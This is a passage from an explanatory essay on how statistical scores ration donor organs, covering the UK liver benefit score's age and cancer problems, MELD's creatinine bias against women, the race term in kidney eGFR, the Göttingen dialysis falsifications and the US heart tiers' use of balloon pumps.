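| Part of it within five years | 1,553 days | 1,702 days |
| Score with the five-year cap | 1,261 days | 813 days |
| Gain with no cap | 14.2 years | 32 years |

Because of the five-year cap, the liver goes to the older patient instead of the younger one. The younger patient's extra 20 years of expected life after the operation add only 149 days to the capped figure.

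Extending the cap modestly would not change this result. With a ten-year horizon, the older patient still ranks higher, with 6.5 years of benefit to the younger patient's 5.8. The younger patient ranks higher only once the horizon reaches about 13 years. To count most of what young adults gain, the designers would need very long follow-up or would have to extrapolate.

There is still a case for giving the liver to the 63-year-old. The score compares having this liver with never having one, but the 30-year-old may survive until another becomes available, while the 63-year-old will probably die within the year. Giving the first liver to the older patient could save both. This is a reasonable argument for ranking by need, which the designers considered but rejected in favour of benefit. However, it depends on the younger patient being offered a liver in time. In the Edinburgh analysis, many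 younger patients had to reach a UKELD above 60, the range for highly urgent disease, before their benefit score made an offer likely. Some older patients reached the same benefit score with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list.

Narayanan and colleagues, who are critical of predictive decision-making about people in general, conclude that the score mostly measures need. They argue that, under the cap, the score counts about four and a half years of life after a transplant for most groups of patients, so this part barely affects the ranking. The Edinburgh medians and the replay of 2013, in which need and benefit performed almost identically, support this. The designers' measure of benefit behaved much like a measure of need with a heavy weight on age.

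### How a cancer diagnosis could raise predicted survival

A separate error affected people with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver. If the software treated a patient as having cancer and nothing else changed, their predicted survival without a transplant could go up. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) described the problem in *The Lancet*.

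The cause was the decision to fit separate models for patients with and without cancer. Each is a Cox model, which starts from a baseline survival curve S₀(t) for a reference patient and adjusts it for everybody else:

S(t | x) = S₀(t)^exp(βx)

Here x stands for the patient's characteristics and β for the weights the software fitted to them. The cancer model has weights for the size and number of tumours, but neither model has a weight for having cancer. The effect of having cancer appears only in the difference between the two baseline curves, so an expert could read every weight in both models and find nothing odd. Narayanan and colleagues point out that somebody had to run patients through both models to see the problem.

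The two baselines came from different groups. Cancer patients on the list tend to have better-functioning livers, with a median bilirubin of 21 micromoles per litre in the original data, against 57 for the others. The models adjust for bilirubin, but they cannot adjust for every difference between the groups. The choice of reference year for registration also shifted the curves a great deal. The designers used the earliest year in each dataset, so the software treated somebody who joined the list in 2019 as if they had joined in 2006, or in 2009 if they had cancer.

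These choices largely determined how many cancer patients got livers. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a results paper of November 2021, replays the scheme's first full year with different reference years and datasets. Cancer patients made up 21% of the list. They ranked first for between 2% and 24% of the livers, depending on the version. The version then in use ranked them first for 5%, but they received 12%, presumably because teams with higher-ranked patients declined some offers.

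Many cancer patients can safely wait, so their low rank does not prove an error. But the score could make a patient with a tumour appear to be in less danger than one with the same blood results and no tumour, which is implausible.

### What the 2022 update changed

By November 2019, the committee that monitors the scheme had raised concern about how few offers cancer patients received, and a working group then spent two years on a revision. It compared 14 versions and rejected those that ranked cancer patients first for less than 10% of livers, as well as those that gave them a larger share of livers than their share of the list. The scheme's own records contained too few deaths after the second year, so the group abandoned baseline curves based on them and built new ones from published death rates. NHS Blood and Transplant switched to the chosen version on 4 October 2022. In May 2023, it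 set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero for patients without cancer.

The update kept the five-year cap, the separate cancer models and the weight on age. The group's own replay showed that the update would probably leave younger adults worse off. The middle column below gives the share of registered patients who received one of the livers in 2018–19, and the last column gives the share who would have ranked first for one under the update.

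| Age | Actual, 2018–19 | Chosen update, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 17–29 | 51% | 39% |
| 30–39 | 39% | 38% |
| 40–49 | 38% | 31% |
| 50–59 | 45% | 41% |
| 60–69 | 55% | 63% |

Part of the shift may have arisen because real teams decline offers and simulated ones do not. The statisticians noticed that younger patients would get fewer livers. They attributed this to cancer patients, who tend to be older and would now get more, and recommended the version anyway. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the developers may not have recognised how severe the age effect was, which could be right even though the developers had seen its direction.

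To be fairer between diseases, the group chose a version of the score that gave cancer patients something closer to their share but lowered total survival. By its own estimates, the new version yielded 3,886 patient-years, compared with 4,086 for the version it replaced, and 48 deaths or removals instead of 49. The group made no comparable allowance for the young, though nothing in the mathematics required it to treat them differently from cancer patients.

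### Who noticed the age effect

A patient group identified the cap as a problem in 2015, three years before the scheme began. When NHS Blood and Transplant asked for comments on the proposal, the group replied, "Capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". It added that young adults would lose years in which they might have started careers and families. The advisory group approved the proposal in principle that May. Soon after the launch, doctors raised similar worries in a 2019 paper for NHS Blood and Transplant on living-donor transplants, warning that the new scheme "may disadvantage selected cohorts of patients".

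The general public did not learn of the warning until November 2023, when the *Financial Times* published an investigation that Narayanan and colleagues recount. It centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with several genetic conditions, including cystic fibrosis. She found out by accident that a score would decide whether she got a liver. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and when she asked the health service to explain, staff repeatedly told her that she would not understand. The scheme gave doctors no way to override the score and patients no way to appeal.

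Meredith worked it out with a public web calculator. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist who also co-wrote the *Lancet* letter on cancer, had built the calculator with his team. Anybody could enter a patient's details, change one of them and see what happened to the score, so a patient could test the effect of her own age without knowing what a Cox model is.

The investigation also quoted Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, who said that people under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. This claim is too strong for the system as a whole, since more than a third of registered patients in their thirties received a liver in 2018–19, either through the score or after others had declined. It is much more accurate about the score alone, given how ill the younger patients in the Edinburgh analysis had to be.

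The age effect was easier to foresee than the cancer error but took longer to attract attention. The monitoring committee could see that cancer patients were getting few offers, and it had an obvious benchmark, their share of the list. But everyone judged the scheme by waiting-list mortality, which was misleading about the age effect because younger patients who wait for years without dying do not add to it. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a patient who received a liver at 39 described waiting more than three years and being too ill to work by the second. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in people in their twenties or thirties.

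One mistake was a bug rather than a statistical error. When NHS Blood and Transplant updated its kidney and pancreas schemes on 11 September 2019, it accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme that affected how many patients appeared on the ranked lists. Staff removed the change eight days later, whereas the cancer revision took almost three years from the first recorded concern. The five-year cap was still in place after both corrections.

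### The case for the score

The scheme's supporters can cite good results. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues compared outcomes before the launch with those in the first two years after it. Deaths on the waiting list fell significantly (p < 0.0001), and patients lived longer after joining the list (p = 0.005). Survival after a transplant did not worsen. The Edinburgh researchers also acknowledge that death rates on the list evened out across age groups once livers began to move from younger to older patients. If older people had previously been more likely to die while waiting, some of that shift corrected an existing disparity.

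The score's share of the improvement is harder to determine. The scheme also began sharing livers nationally, which Narayanan and colleagues suspect helped the sickest patients in regions that had been short of organs. Deaths on the list had already been falling for most diseases among people who registered between 2010 and 2016, before the scheme existed. Later results are mixed. Before the launch, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. In the years since, including the pandemic, NHS Blood and Transplant has recorded between 6% and 12%. The scheme probably saved lives, and probably did so mainly by directing livers to people in immediate danger. A simpler national ranking by need might have done about as well, as it did in the replay of 2013.

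Defenders of the score replied to its critics in *The Lancet* in 2023. According to a reader's summary beneath the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, they noted that deaths on the list had fallen and argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That argument reasonably explains why cancer patients as a group might rank low, but not why adding a tumour to an otherwise identical patient should lengthen predicted survival without a transplant.

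The same reader rightly pointed out that the alternatives, UKELD and the US liver score MELD, are also statistical formulas, and that MELD has its own difficulties with cancer patients. Going back to an older score would still have meant choosing what to measure.

### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant began a formal review of the scheme, and in April 2025 seven patient organisations sent it a joint response. The organisations accepted that fewer people were dying on the waiting list. They asked for an independent review of the calculation, for quality of life to count, and for years of life beyond the five-year cap to be given more weight now that longer records existed.

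The draft recommendations went further than adjusting the cap. *NLOS*, PSC Support's response of 29 September 2025, refers to a score based on need, which would include quality of life and clinical factors that UKELD leaves out. Age would no longer enter the score as an unadjusted variable. Patients could appeal against their priority, starting immediately, and they and their doctors would get an official calculator. Cancer patients and those with rarer conditions would join a single list, with standard exception points for some diagnoses.

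A score based on need would make the cap irrelevant, because it would not have to predict life after the transplant. But it would not remove the age effect by itself. Nearly all of the gap between the Edinburgh groups came from predicted survival without a transplant, which is what a need score measures, so the recommendation on age matters at least as much as the change to a need score. Even with both changes, younger patients would not get what the joint response asked for, because equally ill people would rank equally and the decades a young adult stands to gain would still not affect the ranking.

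PSC Support welcomed the proposals but was worried about the timetable. It said the review had found that advisers had agreed on adjustments to the scheme that were still not made more than five years later, and it wanted those changes made first. It also asked that centres keep control of livers from donors whose hearts had stopped until the new system had proved fair, because doctors had used those livers to help patients whom the score left waiting. The supply of such livers may grow. NICE's *Novel life-saving liver procedure recommended, potentially enabling hundreds more transplants* (2026) reports that since April 2026 the government has funded routine use of a technique that restores blood flow to organs after the donor's heart stops, and that all ten retrieval centres are expected to offer it by 2027.

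The review was complete by the end of 2025. In the *Medical Director Bulletin* for December 2025 and January 2026, Manas (2025) thanked the review's chair, Doug Thorburn, who had also chaired the advisory group behind the 2022 update and co-written the paper by Allen and colleagues. Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe became responsible for carrying out the recommendations. Rowe had sat on the working group for the 2022 update and had also co-written the *Lancet* letter that called the score's output implausible.

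Manas gave no date for a new score. In a late 2025 paper, *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission*, NHS Blood and Transplant was still reminding centres to send in test results so that the software could calculate benefit scores correctly. Its public page on the scheme, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, still describes the Transplant Benefit Score as the way to find the patient "who will receive the most benefit" from a liver.

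## A kidney blood test in the liver and kidney transplant formulas

The United States already ranks liver patients by need, as the British reviewers proposed. Its MELD score has no five-year cap and predicts death within three months, which is close to the intended aim. The weak point was one of the score's inputs, the creatinine blood test, because creatinine levels depend on how much muscle a person has as well as on the kidneys. The same test determined when many American kidney patients could start accumulating waiting time, and it is part of the organ-failure score that hospitals planned to use to ration ventilators.

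### Three blood tests

MELD's developers designed it for a different decision. Lee and colleagues explain that it first predicted survival in patients who received a shunt to relieve pressure in the veins of the liver. Later studies showed that it also predicted deaths on the transplant list. Its inputs are bilirubin, the international normalized ratio (INR), which rises as blood takes longer to clot, and creatinine, because the kidneys often fail along with the liver. The version that the United States adopted in February 2002 was:

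MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

The natural logarithm (ln) makes each doubling of a test result worth a fixed number of points: 2.6 for bilirubin, 7.8 for INR and 6.6 for creatinine. Any result below 1 counts as 1, creatinine above 4 milligrams per decilitre counts as 4, and the final score is a whole number from 6 to 40. The risk of dying within three months is 1% at a score of 6 and 98% at a score of 40, according to BGH (2017), a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice in a liver allocation case.

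MELD improved on the Child-Turcotte-Pugh classification, which left much to doctors' opinion because they had to grade a patient's confusion and abdominal fluid, and which did not count kidney function. Lee and colleagues report that MELD predicted three-month deaths better and that deaths on the waiting list fell after its adoption. Early deaths after transplants rose slightly, as expected when sicker people get the livers. In 2016 the OPTN added blood sodium, a further sign of advanced disease, to make MELD-Na. Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*, credit that change with a 27% fall in deaths on the list.

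### Why creatinine hides kidney failure in women

Women have less muscle than men on average and so produce less creatinine. A woman can therefore have a more reassuring test result than a man whose kidneys are equally weak. Kidney specialists have long allowed for this by including the patient's sex in the equations that use creatinine to estimate the glomerular filtration rate, the volume of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. MELD used the creatinine result without adjusting for sex.

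A man and a woman, both aged 55, each have a bilirubin of 3.0 and an INR of 1.5. His creatinine is 1.9 and hers is 1.5. The equation that US laboratories now use gives both a filtration rate of about 41 millilitres per minute (adjusted for body size), so their kidneys are equally weak. Bilirubin, INR and the constant give each of them 15.12 points. Creatinine then adds 9.57 × ln(1.9) = 6.14 points for him and 9.57 × ln(1.5) = 3.88 for her. His score is 21 and hers is 19, so he gets the first offer.

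That difference of 2.3 points is close to the upper end of earlier research cited by Di Napoli and colleagues, which put the understatement for women at up to 2.4 points. The formula's floor of 1 for creatinine causes a second, less obvious loss. If the woman's creatinine rose from 0.6 to 1.0, her MELD score would not change, even though her estimated filtration rate would fall from about 106 to 67.

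Women fare worse than men on liver waiting lists. *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents* reviews studies in which women had 30% higher odds of death than men and a 10% higher risk of being removed from the list because they had become too sick. Women's transplant rate was 9% below men's before MELD and 14% below afterwards. The earlier 9% gap suggests that MELD widened an existing disparity, although *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities* asserts that MELD created new ones.

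Creatinine explains only part of the bias against women, who also face two disadvantages that no correction to a blood test could remove. Lee and colleagues attribute the bias largely to height, since a small woman often cannot take a liver from an average-sized donor. Women also receive fewer exception points, because liver cancer, a common reason for granting these points, is more frequent in men.

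### MELD 3.0

Kim and colleagues published a revised score, MELD 3.0, in 2021, and the OPTN switched to it in July 2023:

MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 × ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 × (137 − sodium) − 0.24 × (137 − sodium) × ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 × ln(INR) + 11.14 × ln(creatinine) + 1.85 × (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 × (3.5 − albumin) × ln(creatinine) + 6

The liver makes the protein albumin, so a low level is a bad sign. The two product terms make bilirubin count for less when sodium is low, and creatinine count for less when albumin is low. Creatinine now has a ceiling of 3.0 instead of 4.0. Women get 1.33 extra points before rounding.

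The extra points close only part of the gap in the example. If both patients have normal sodium and albumin, those terms are zero and the scores are as follows.

| | Man | Woman | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MELD | 21.3 | 19.0 | 2.3 |
| MELD 3.0 without the points for women | 21.8 | 19.2 | 2.6 |
| MELD 3.0 | 21.8 | 20.5 | 1.3 |

When albumin is normal, MELD 3.0 gives creatinine more weight than the original MELD did, so the woman's disadvantage is larger before the 1.33 points reduce it. At a low albumin of 2.5, the remaining difference shrinks to 0.9 points.

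The formula uses sex as a proxy for muscle, which distorts creatinine, so a muscular woman gets the 1.33 points and a frail man with very little muscle does not. Di Napoli and colleagues report that the developers considered height but judged that sex had a larger and more consistent effect. They also cite earlier work suggesting that one or two points for the shortest 8% of women on the list would be enough to reduce their deaths. Another score, GEMA-Na, replaces creatinine with an estimate of the filtration rate. Because MELD includes sex, the OPTN also had to define it. Duong, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Reply*, describe how the network replaced the field "Gender" with "Birth sex" and added a separate entry for the sex to use in calculating MELD, which matters for transgender patients.

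Evidence on the results of MELD 3.0 is limited. In the original research, it correctly moved 15% of women and 4% of men to a different risk category. A simulation by Kim and colleagues predicted 7,788 deaths on the waiting list under MELD 3.0, compared with 7,850 under MELD-Na, a reduction of less than 1%. *Sex-based Disparities in Liver Transplantation for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* calls the effect on women with liver cancer unclear.

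Di Napoli and colleagues compared patients who joined the list in the year or so before the switch with those who joined afterwards, and concluded that MELD 3.0 had failed to close the survival gap. Before the switch, 92.9% of women and 93.9% of men survived 180 days on the list, compared with 92.3% and 92.8% afterwards. Survival fell more for men than for women, so the gap narrowed from 0.95 to 0.51 percentage points. The researchers did not find this narrowing statistically significant, and it may be due to chance. Their headline figure, a 16% higher hazard of death for women, is an average across both periods, so it can't show whether the new score helped. They also describe the two periods as equal, but the dates they give cover about 320 and 415 days. Although the study is good evidence that women are still at a disadvantage, it is only weak support for the claim that MELD 3.0 made no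 difference.

### The race coefficient in kidney listing

MELD lacked an adjustment that women needed, but the designers of kidney equations included one for race that harmed Black patients.

In the United States, an adult can start accumulating waiting time for a kidney when the filtration rate falls to 20 or when dialysis starts, whichever comes first. Waiting time counts heavily in kidney allocation, so an early start is valuable. Doctors usually estimate the filtration rate from the level of creatinine in the blood. In 1999, researchers changed the equation to give Black patients a higher result than other patients with the same creatinine, age and sex. WHYY reports that the researchers relied on studies with few Black participants and on a false theory about differences in creatinine levels. For years, many laboratories reported two results, one for Black patients and one for everyone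 else.

A later version of the equation, from 2009, multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.159. A patient whose rate would otherwise have been 18 had an official rate of 20.9, above the cutoff of 20, and did not qualify. The unadjusted rate had to fall to 17.3 before the patient qualified. A patient who loses two units of kidney function a year takes about 16 months to go from 20 to 17.3, and a patient with a slower decline takes longer. None of that time is on the record as waiting time when the hospital ranks candidates.

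Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, studied 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease and confirmed that these patients reached the threshold sooner when the calculation left out race. The researchers also found that the common estimates matched directly measured kidney function poorly, so the multiplier was one of several errors.

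The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force in 2020 and the following year recommended a new equation that uses only creatinine, age and sex. Its developers refitted the whole equation instead of just deleting the race multiplier. Removing race still involved a trade-off. In 2021, Inker and colleagues compared both equations with measured filtration rates. The old one overestimated kidney function in Black participants by a median of 3.7 units, while the new one underestimated it by 3.6 in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in everyone else. Those errors cover the whole range of kidney function and would be smaller near the threshold of 20, but they mean that Black patients now tend to qualify a little early and other patients a little late.

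The OPTN banned race-based calculations for new registrations from 27 July 2022. As *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out, the ban did nothing for Black patients already on the list who had started late because of the old equation.

### Giving back the lost time

A second rule, in force from 5 January 2023, dealt with those patients. According to *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025), it required every kidney programme to review its whole list within a year, identify Black candidates who would have qualified earlier under a race-free calculation, and ask the OPTN to backdate their waiting time. Programmes must also assess each new candidate.

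More than 21,000 candidates have received credit, with a median of 1.7 years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). This is a large correction, since the average wait for a kidney is three to five years. The newspaper was reporting on a study by Khazanchi and colleagues of 181,314 candidates and the transplants performed between January 2022 and June 2025 (HealthDay, 2026). The transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings just after the change and then levelled off. By the end of the study, 7,484 of the candidates with credit had received a kidney.

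Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any credit. Some had never been eligible because their kidney disease was discovered only when they needed emergency dialysis, and waiting time counts from the start of dialysis whatever the equation gives. Others could not provide the old laboratory results that the rule requires, which staff sometimes had to trace through several hospitals in different parts of the country. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible Black patients at one transplant centre. Of these, 109 received credit and 104 did not because the required records were missing. Another 26 had already had a transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died. The credits ranged from one month to 21 years.

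A patient's chance of credit therefore depends partly on how well earlier doctors kept records and how hard the current hospital searches for those records. Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* reports that centres used the credits unevenly. Poff's paper, which went to the OPTN board in June 2025, proposed that programmes write down which sources they will search and tell every candidate whether they found supporting documents.

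Kidneys are scarce, so moving one candidate up the list moves others down. L. Ebony Boulware, a physician who wrote a commentary on Khazanchi's study, said the findings suggest that the policy did not harm people of other races. Their transplant rate did not change significantly, and white patients still had the highest rate. But the loss would be hard to detect, because it was spread over a much larger group while the total number of transplants was growing. Some candidates almost certainly waited longer than they otherwise would have. The better defence of the policy is that these candidates had been ahead only because of the faulty equation.

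Another objection is that the remedy depends on race, as the error did, because only people whom a hospital has registered as Black or African American can get credit. Poff reports concern in the public comments that hospitals might exclude candidates of mixed background. The federal government has also hardened its general position on race. The Federalist (2026), a conservative outlet, quotes a rule on a separate kidney payment scheme which states that transplant decisions "should not be made on the basis of race." The rule does not cover the waiting-time credits, but they are hard to reconcile with its principle. In the credits' favour, race alone does not qualify a patient, whose own records must also contain evidence of a particular miscalculation. It is also hard to see how a remedy could find the people affected without asking about race, since the laboratories had applied the multiplier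 by race.

Anthony Randall, a Black kidney candidate, sued UNOS and the Cedars-Sinai medical centre over the adjustment, alleging that evidence against it had emerged in 2011, eleven years before the ban. In March 2024 a federal judge allowed his discrimination claims to proceed, according to Midpage's summary of the ruling (2024). The judge rejected his request for an injunction because he had since received a kidney. By February 2026 the court was considering whether to let him represent a class of patients, according to Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026).

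Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports UNOS's defence that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals should calculate the scores. That may work as a legal argument, but this silence was the flaw in the design. The allocation rule set a threshold of 20 and left the choice of equation to hospitals and laboratories, so anyone who checked the rule for a race term would have found none.

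### The dialysis that never took place

In 2012 Germans learned that doctors at several transplant centres had made their patients look sicker than they were. In the best-documented falsifications, at the university hospital in Göttingen, doctors exploited MELD's rule for dialysis patients, which corrects another defect of the creatinine test. Dialysis removes creatinine from the blood, so a patient whose kidneys have stopped working may have a fairly good test result just after treatment. MELD therefore sets creatinine to 4.0, the maximum, for anyone who has had two dialysis sessions in the past week, regardless of the test result.

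The correction is sensible, but it meant that reporting dialysis could greatly raise a patient's score. A patient with a bilirubin of 3.0, an INR of 1.5 and a healthy creatinine of 1.0 has a MELD score of 15. Reporting two dialysis sessions raises it to 28. Eurotransplant, the foundation that allocates organs in Germany and seven other countries, relied on hospitals for this information. Duttge writes in *Manipulationen in der Transplantationsmedizin und die Frage nach ihrer angemessenen Sanktionierung* that hardly anyone now seriously disputes that transparency and effective control were badly lacking at the time.

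Scarcity had also raised the score a patient needed for a transplant. Germany adopted MELD in 2006 to reduce deaths on the waiting list. *The Effects of MELD-Based Liver Allocation on Patient Survival* reports that the average score at transplant in one Berlin hospital rose from 15.8 in 2005 to 20.1 in 2012, while five-year survival fell from 79.9% to 60.3%. Across the country, deaths on the list nearly doubled relative to the number of active patients. The hospital's annual transplants fell by half over the same years, so the formula can't account for all of the change. Still, Germany, where donors were scarcer, did not repeat the American experience of 2002.

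Prosecutors charged the Göttingen surgeon with attempted manslaughter in 11 cases and with causing bodily harm resulting in death in three. The regional court acquitted him in May 2015. The prosecution appealed the acquittal in eight of the attempted manslaughter cases, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld it on 28 June 2017.

In six of the eight cases, the surgeon had arranged for Eurotransplant to receive reports of two dialysis sessions that never happened, and each patient then received a liver. The reports were clearly false, but intent to kill was hard to prove. The court had to decide whether the surgeon believed that the patient he displaced would almost certainly have lived longer with that liver, and whether he accepted that the patient might die. He said he had trusted that a patient near the top of the list would get another offer in time. The judges found this credible because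 patients with high scores usually received more offers than they needed. For people further down the list, the effect of one false report was too unpredictable for him to foresee. The regional court also found no evidence that he had taken improper payments, and all of the operations were medically urgent.

The other two cases involved patients with alcoholic liver disease whom he had put on the list before they had gone six months without drinking. The court held that the guidelines' strict exclusion of such patients lacked a sufficient medical basis, so violating it could not be a crime.

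Homicide law was a poor fit for what he had done. Falsifying a score deprives another patient of a liver, but usually nobody can establish who that patient was or whether they died as a result. German legislators had already responded in 2013 by making the false report itself an offence. Anyone who misreports a patient's health to gain priority now faces up to two years in prison, according to a joint statement by the German Medical Association, the health ministry and other bodies (Bundesärztekammer, 2017). The ministry must also approve the association's allocation guidelines, and an audit commission checks whether transplant centres follow them. The association changed the alcohol rule to allow justified exceptions.

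These reforms made lying riskier without reducing the reward. *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver*, a later study of German laboratories, describes the same dialysis rule, with creatinine still set to 4.0. MELD 3.0's ceiling of 3.0 would lower creatinine's maximum contribution to the score by only about one point. The dialysis correction is medically justified for patients with failed kidneys, so requiring proof of each dialysis session is a more effective safeguard.

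Many Germans blamed the scandal for a shortage of donors. Organ donations fell by a third between 2010 and 2017, when the country had 797 donors and 9,697 people waiting for an organ. *Evaluation of underidentification of potential organ donors in German hospitals* casts doubt on the idea that lost trust was the main cause, because public support for donation stayed high and the share of Germans carrying a donor card almost doubled in a decade.

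## Treatment as a sign of urgency: the US heart tiers of 2018

Since 18 October 2018, a US patient's place in line for a donor heart has depended largely on which drug or device the patient is on. Doctors choose the treatment, so they can raise a patient's priority without lying, whereas the surgeon in Göttingen had to report dialysis that never took place. The designers used treatment as a proxy for the risk of dying on the waiting list, and it was a fairly good proxy until so much priority depended on it.

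### Six tiers instead of three

The old system had three tiers, and patients in the top one faced very different risks. *A Comprehensive Review of the 2018 United Network for Organ Sharing* (Quader, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes how fairly stable patients on high-dose drugs shared that tier with people who depended on a machine to stay alive. Centres also relied heavily on exceptions. The OPTN replaced the three tiers with six statuses and began offering hearts to the most urgent patients within 500 nautical miles of the donor.

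Most of the tiers depend on a few treatments. Inotropes are intravenous drugs that make the heart beat more strongly. An intra-aortic balloon pump is a catheter-mounted balloon in the body's main artery that inflates between heartbeats to push blood along and deflates to ease the next beat. The Impella is a small pump that doctors thread through a blood vessel into the heart. ECMO (extracorporeal membrane oxygenation) is a machine outside the body that adds oxygen to the blood and pumps it round. A durable left ventricular assist device (LVAD) is a surgically implanted pump that a patient can live with at home for years.

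| Tier | Typical ways to qualify |
|---|---|
| 1 | ECMO |
| 2 | Balloon pump, Impella or total artificial heart |
| 3 | High-dose or multiple inotropes with close monitoring; LVAD with certain complications |
| 4 | Stable LVAD; inotropes without close monitoring; some congenital and heart-muscle diseases |
| 5 | Need for a second organ as well as a heart |
| 6 | All other candidates |

Ranking patients by treatment was reasonable because patients who need stronger support are generally in more danger, and an auditor can check whether a patient has a pump much more easily than whether a doctor has judged urgency correctly. To enter tier 2, a patient with a balloon pump also had to meet numerical criteria for cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood to keep the organs working.

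But doctors could reasonably treat many patients who meet those criteria with either drugs or a balloon pump. According to *Time to rethink the prioritization of IABP patients in heart allocation systems* (2025), large randomised trials found no survival benefit from balloon pumps in shock after a heart attack. Many transplant candidates have long-standing heart failure instead, so those trials don't settle how to treat them. The balloon pump is also cheap and easy to insert. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* adds that patients can walk and exercise with one if it goes in through an artery near the shoulder.

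### One patient, two possible tiers

A hypothetical patient is in hospital with worsening heart failure. Her systolic blood pressure is 86 millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Her heart pumps 1.7 litres a minute for each square metre of body surface, a measure called the cardiac index. Her wedge pressure, which rises as blood backs up into the lungs, is 20 mmHg. She meets all three limits that OPTN's *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (2023) set out for cardiogenic shock: a systolic blood pressure below 90, a cardiac index below 1.8 without inotropes and a wedge pressure above 15.

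Her doctors could start milrinone, an inotrope, at 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute and monitor her closely, which would put her in tier 3. Or they could insert a balloon pump, which would put her in tier 2. Her condition when they decide is the same either way, but with the balloon pump she would rank ahead of everyone in tier 3.

*Impact of the new heart allocation policy* examines patients with congenital heart disease or with diseases that stiffen or thicken the heart muscle. Most joined the list in tier 4, but they tended to be in tier 2 by the time of the transplant, apparently because of balloon pumps. The OPTN had created exceptions for these diseases, but doctors seem to have used the pumps instead. Some of the patients had no doubt become sicker while they waited.

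### A warning and a failed forecast

Commenters warned the OPTN of this risk in two rounds of consultation in 2016, before it adopted the tiers, according to a briefing for the network's board (Carmack, 2023). They predicted that centres would use balloon pumps to move patients into a higher tier, since a balloon pump is easier to insert than some devices that earned less priority. The committee then checked death rates on the waiting list and found that candidates with balloon pumps died about as often as others in the proposed tier 2. It therefore kept the pump in that tier but tightened the criteria.

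Those death rates came from a period when a patient on high-dose inotropes could be in the same top tier as a patient with a balloon pump. Doctors had less reason to choose the pump for the sake of priority, so its use was better evidence that a patient needed one. The committee needed to know how ill balloon-pump patients would be under the new rules, but it had measured this under the old ones.

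The simulations of the new policy had the same weakness. They applied the new rules to past candidates with the treatments those candidates had received, which assumed that doctors wouldn't change treatments in response to the policy. The statisticians who simulated 2013 for the UK liver scheme also left the records unchanged, but that was safer because doctors can't change a patient's age.

William Parker, a physician at the University of Chicago, and his colleagues measured how far practice departed from this assumption. If doctors had gone on treating patients as before, about 6% of candidates would have joined the list in the top two tiers, but more than 25% did.

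Suppose that under the old rules 100 candidates have balloon pumps, and 10 would die within a month without a transplant. Under the new rules, doctors give pumps to another 200 candidates who are less ill, 8 of whom would die within a month without a transplant. The death rate among candidates with balloon pumps falls from 10% to 6%, though nobody's health has changed. The 200 newcomers now have the same priority as the 100 patients the designers intended the tier for.

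Something similar happened in practice. A review in October 2022 found that death rates among candidates with balloon pumps had become closer to those in tier 3 than to those in tier 2 as a whole. The designers could have tested for this with a second simulation in which every eligible patient received whichever treatment earned the highest tier. This would have exaggerated the shift but shown how much damage a change in medical practice could do.

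### Where balloon-pump use rose

In 2020, Parker, Chung and colleagues compared 1,567 candidates who joined the list after the change with 1,606 who joined before it, in *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers*. Carmack reports that they found fewer candidates on inotropes after the change and suggested that centres were turning to mechanical devices, mainly balloon pumps, to get candidates higher priority. The criteria for shock restrained this shift less than they had expected. Carmack also reports that the share of candidates with a balloon pump at the time of transplant rose from 13% before the change to nearly 40% afterwards.

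Ran, Chung and colleagues (2021) found in *Geographic Variation in Candidate Listing Behavior Under the New Heart Allocation Policy* that use of the high tiers was higher than expected at almost every centre, though by very different amounts. Centres in areas where high-priority patients had received transplants at a high rate under the old system had nearly ten times the average centre's odds of listing a candidate in a high tier.

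Hospitals that don't perform heart transplants provide the best evidence that the new tiers caused the shift. CTSNet's *Use of Temporary Mechanical Circulatory Support for Management of Cardiogenic Shock* summarises a study of patients admitted with shock from heart failure. After the change, use of mechanical support rose from 25% to 43% at transplant centres but stayed the same at other hospitals. If doctors had just learned that the devices worked better than drugs, use should have risen at both kinds of hospital. The comparison isn't perfect, because a transplant centre has a medical reason to use a short-term device when a heart is likely to arrive within days.

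### Gaming, or loyalty to the patient

The harshest explanation is that doctors gave patients needless treatment to raise their priority for a transplant. The OPTN had examined this practice in a 2018 ethics paper, four months before the tiers took effect.

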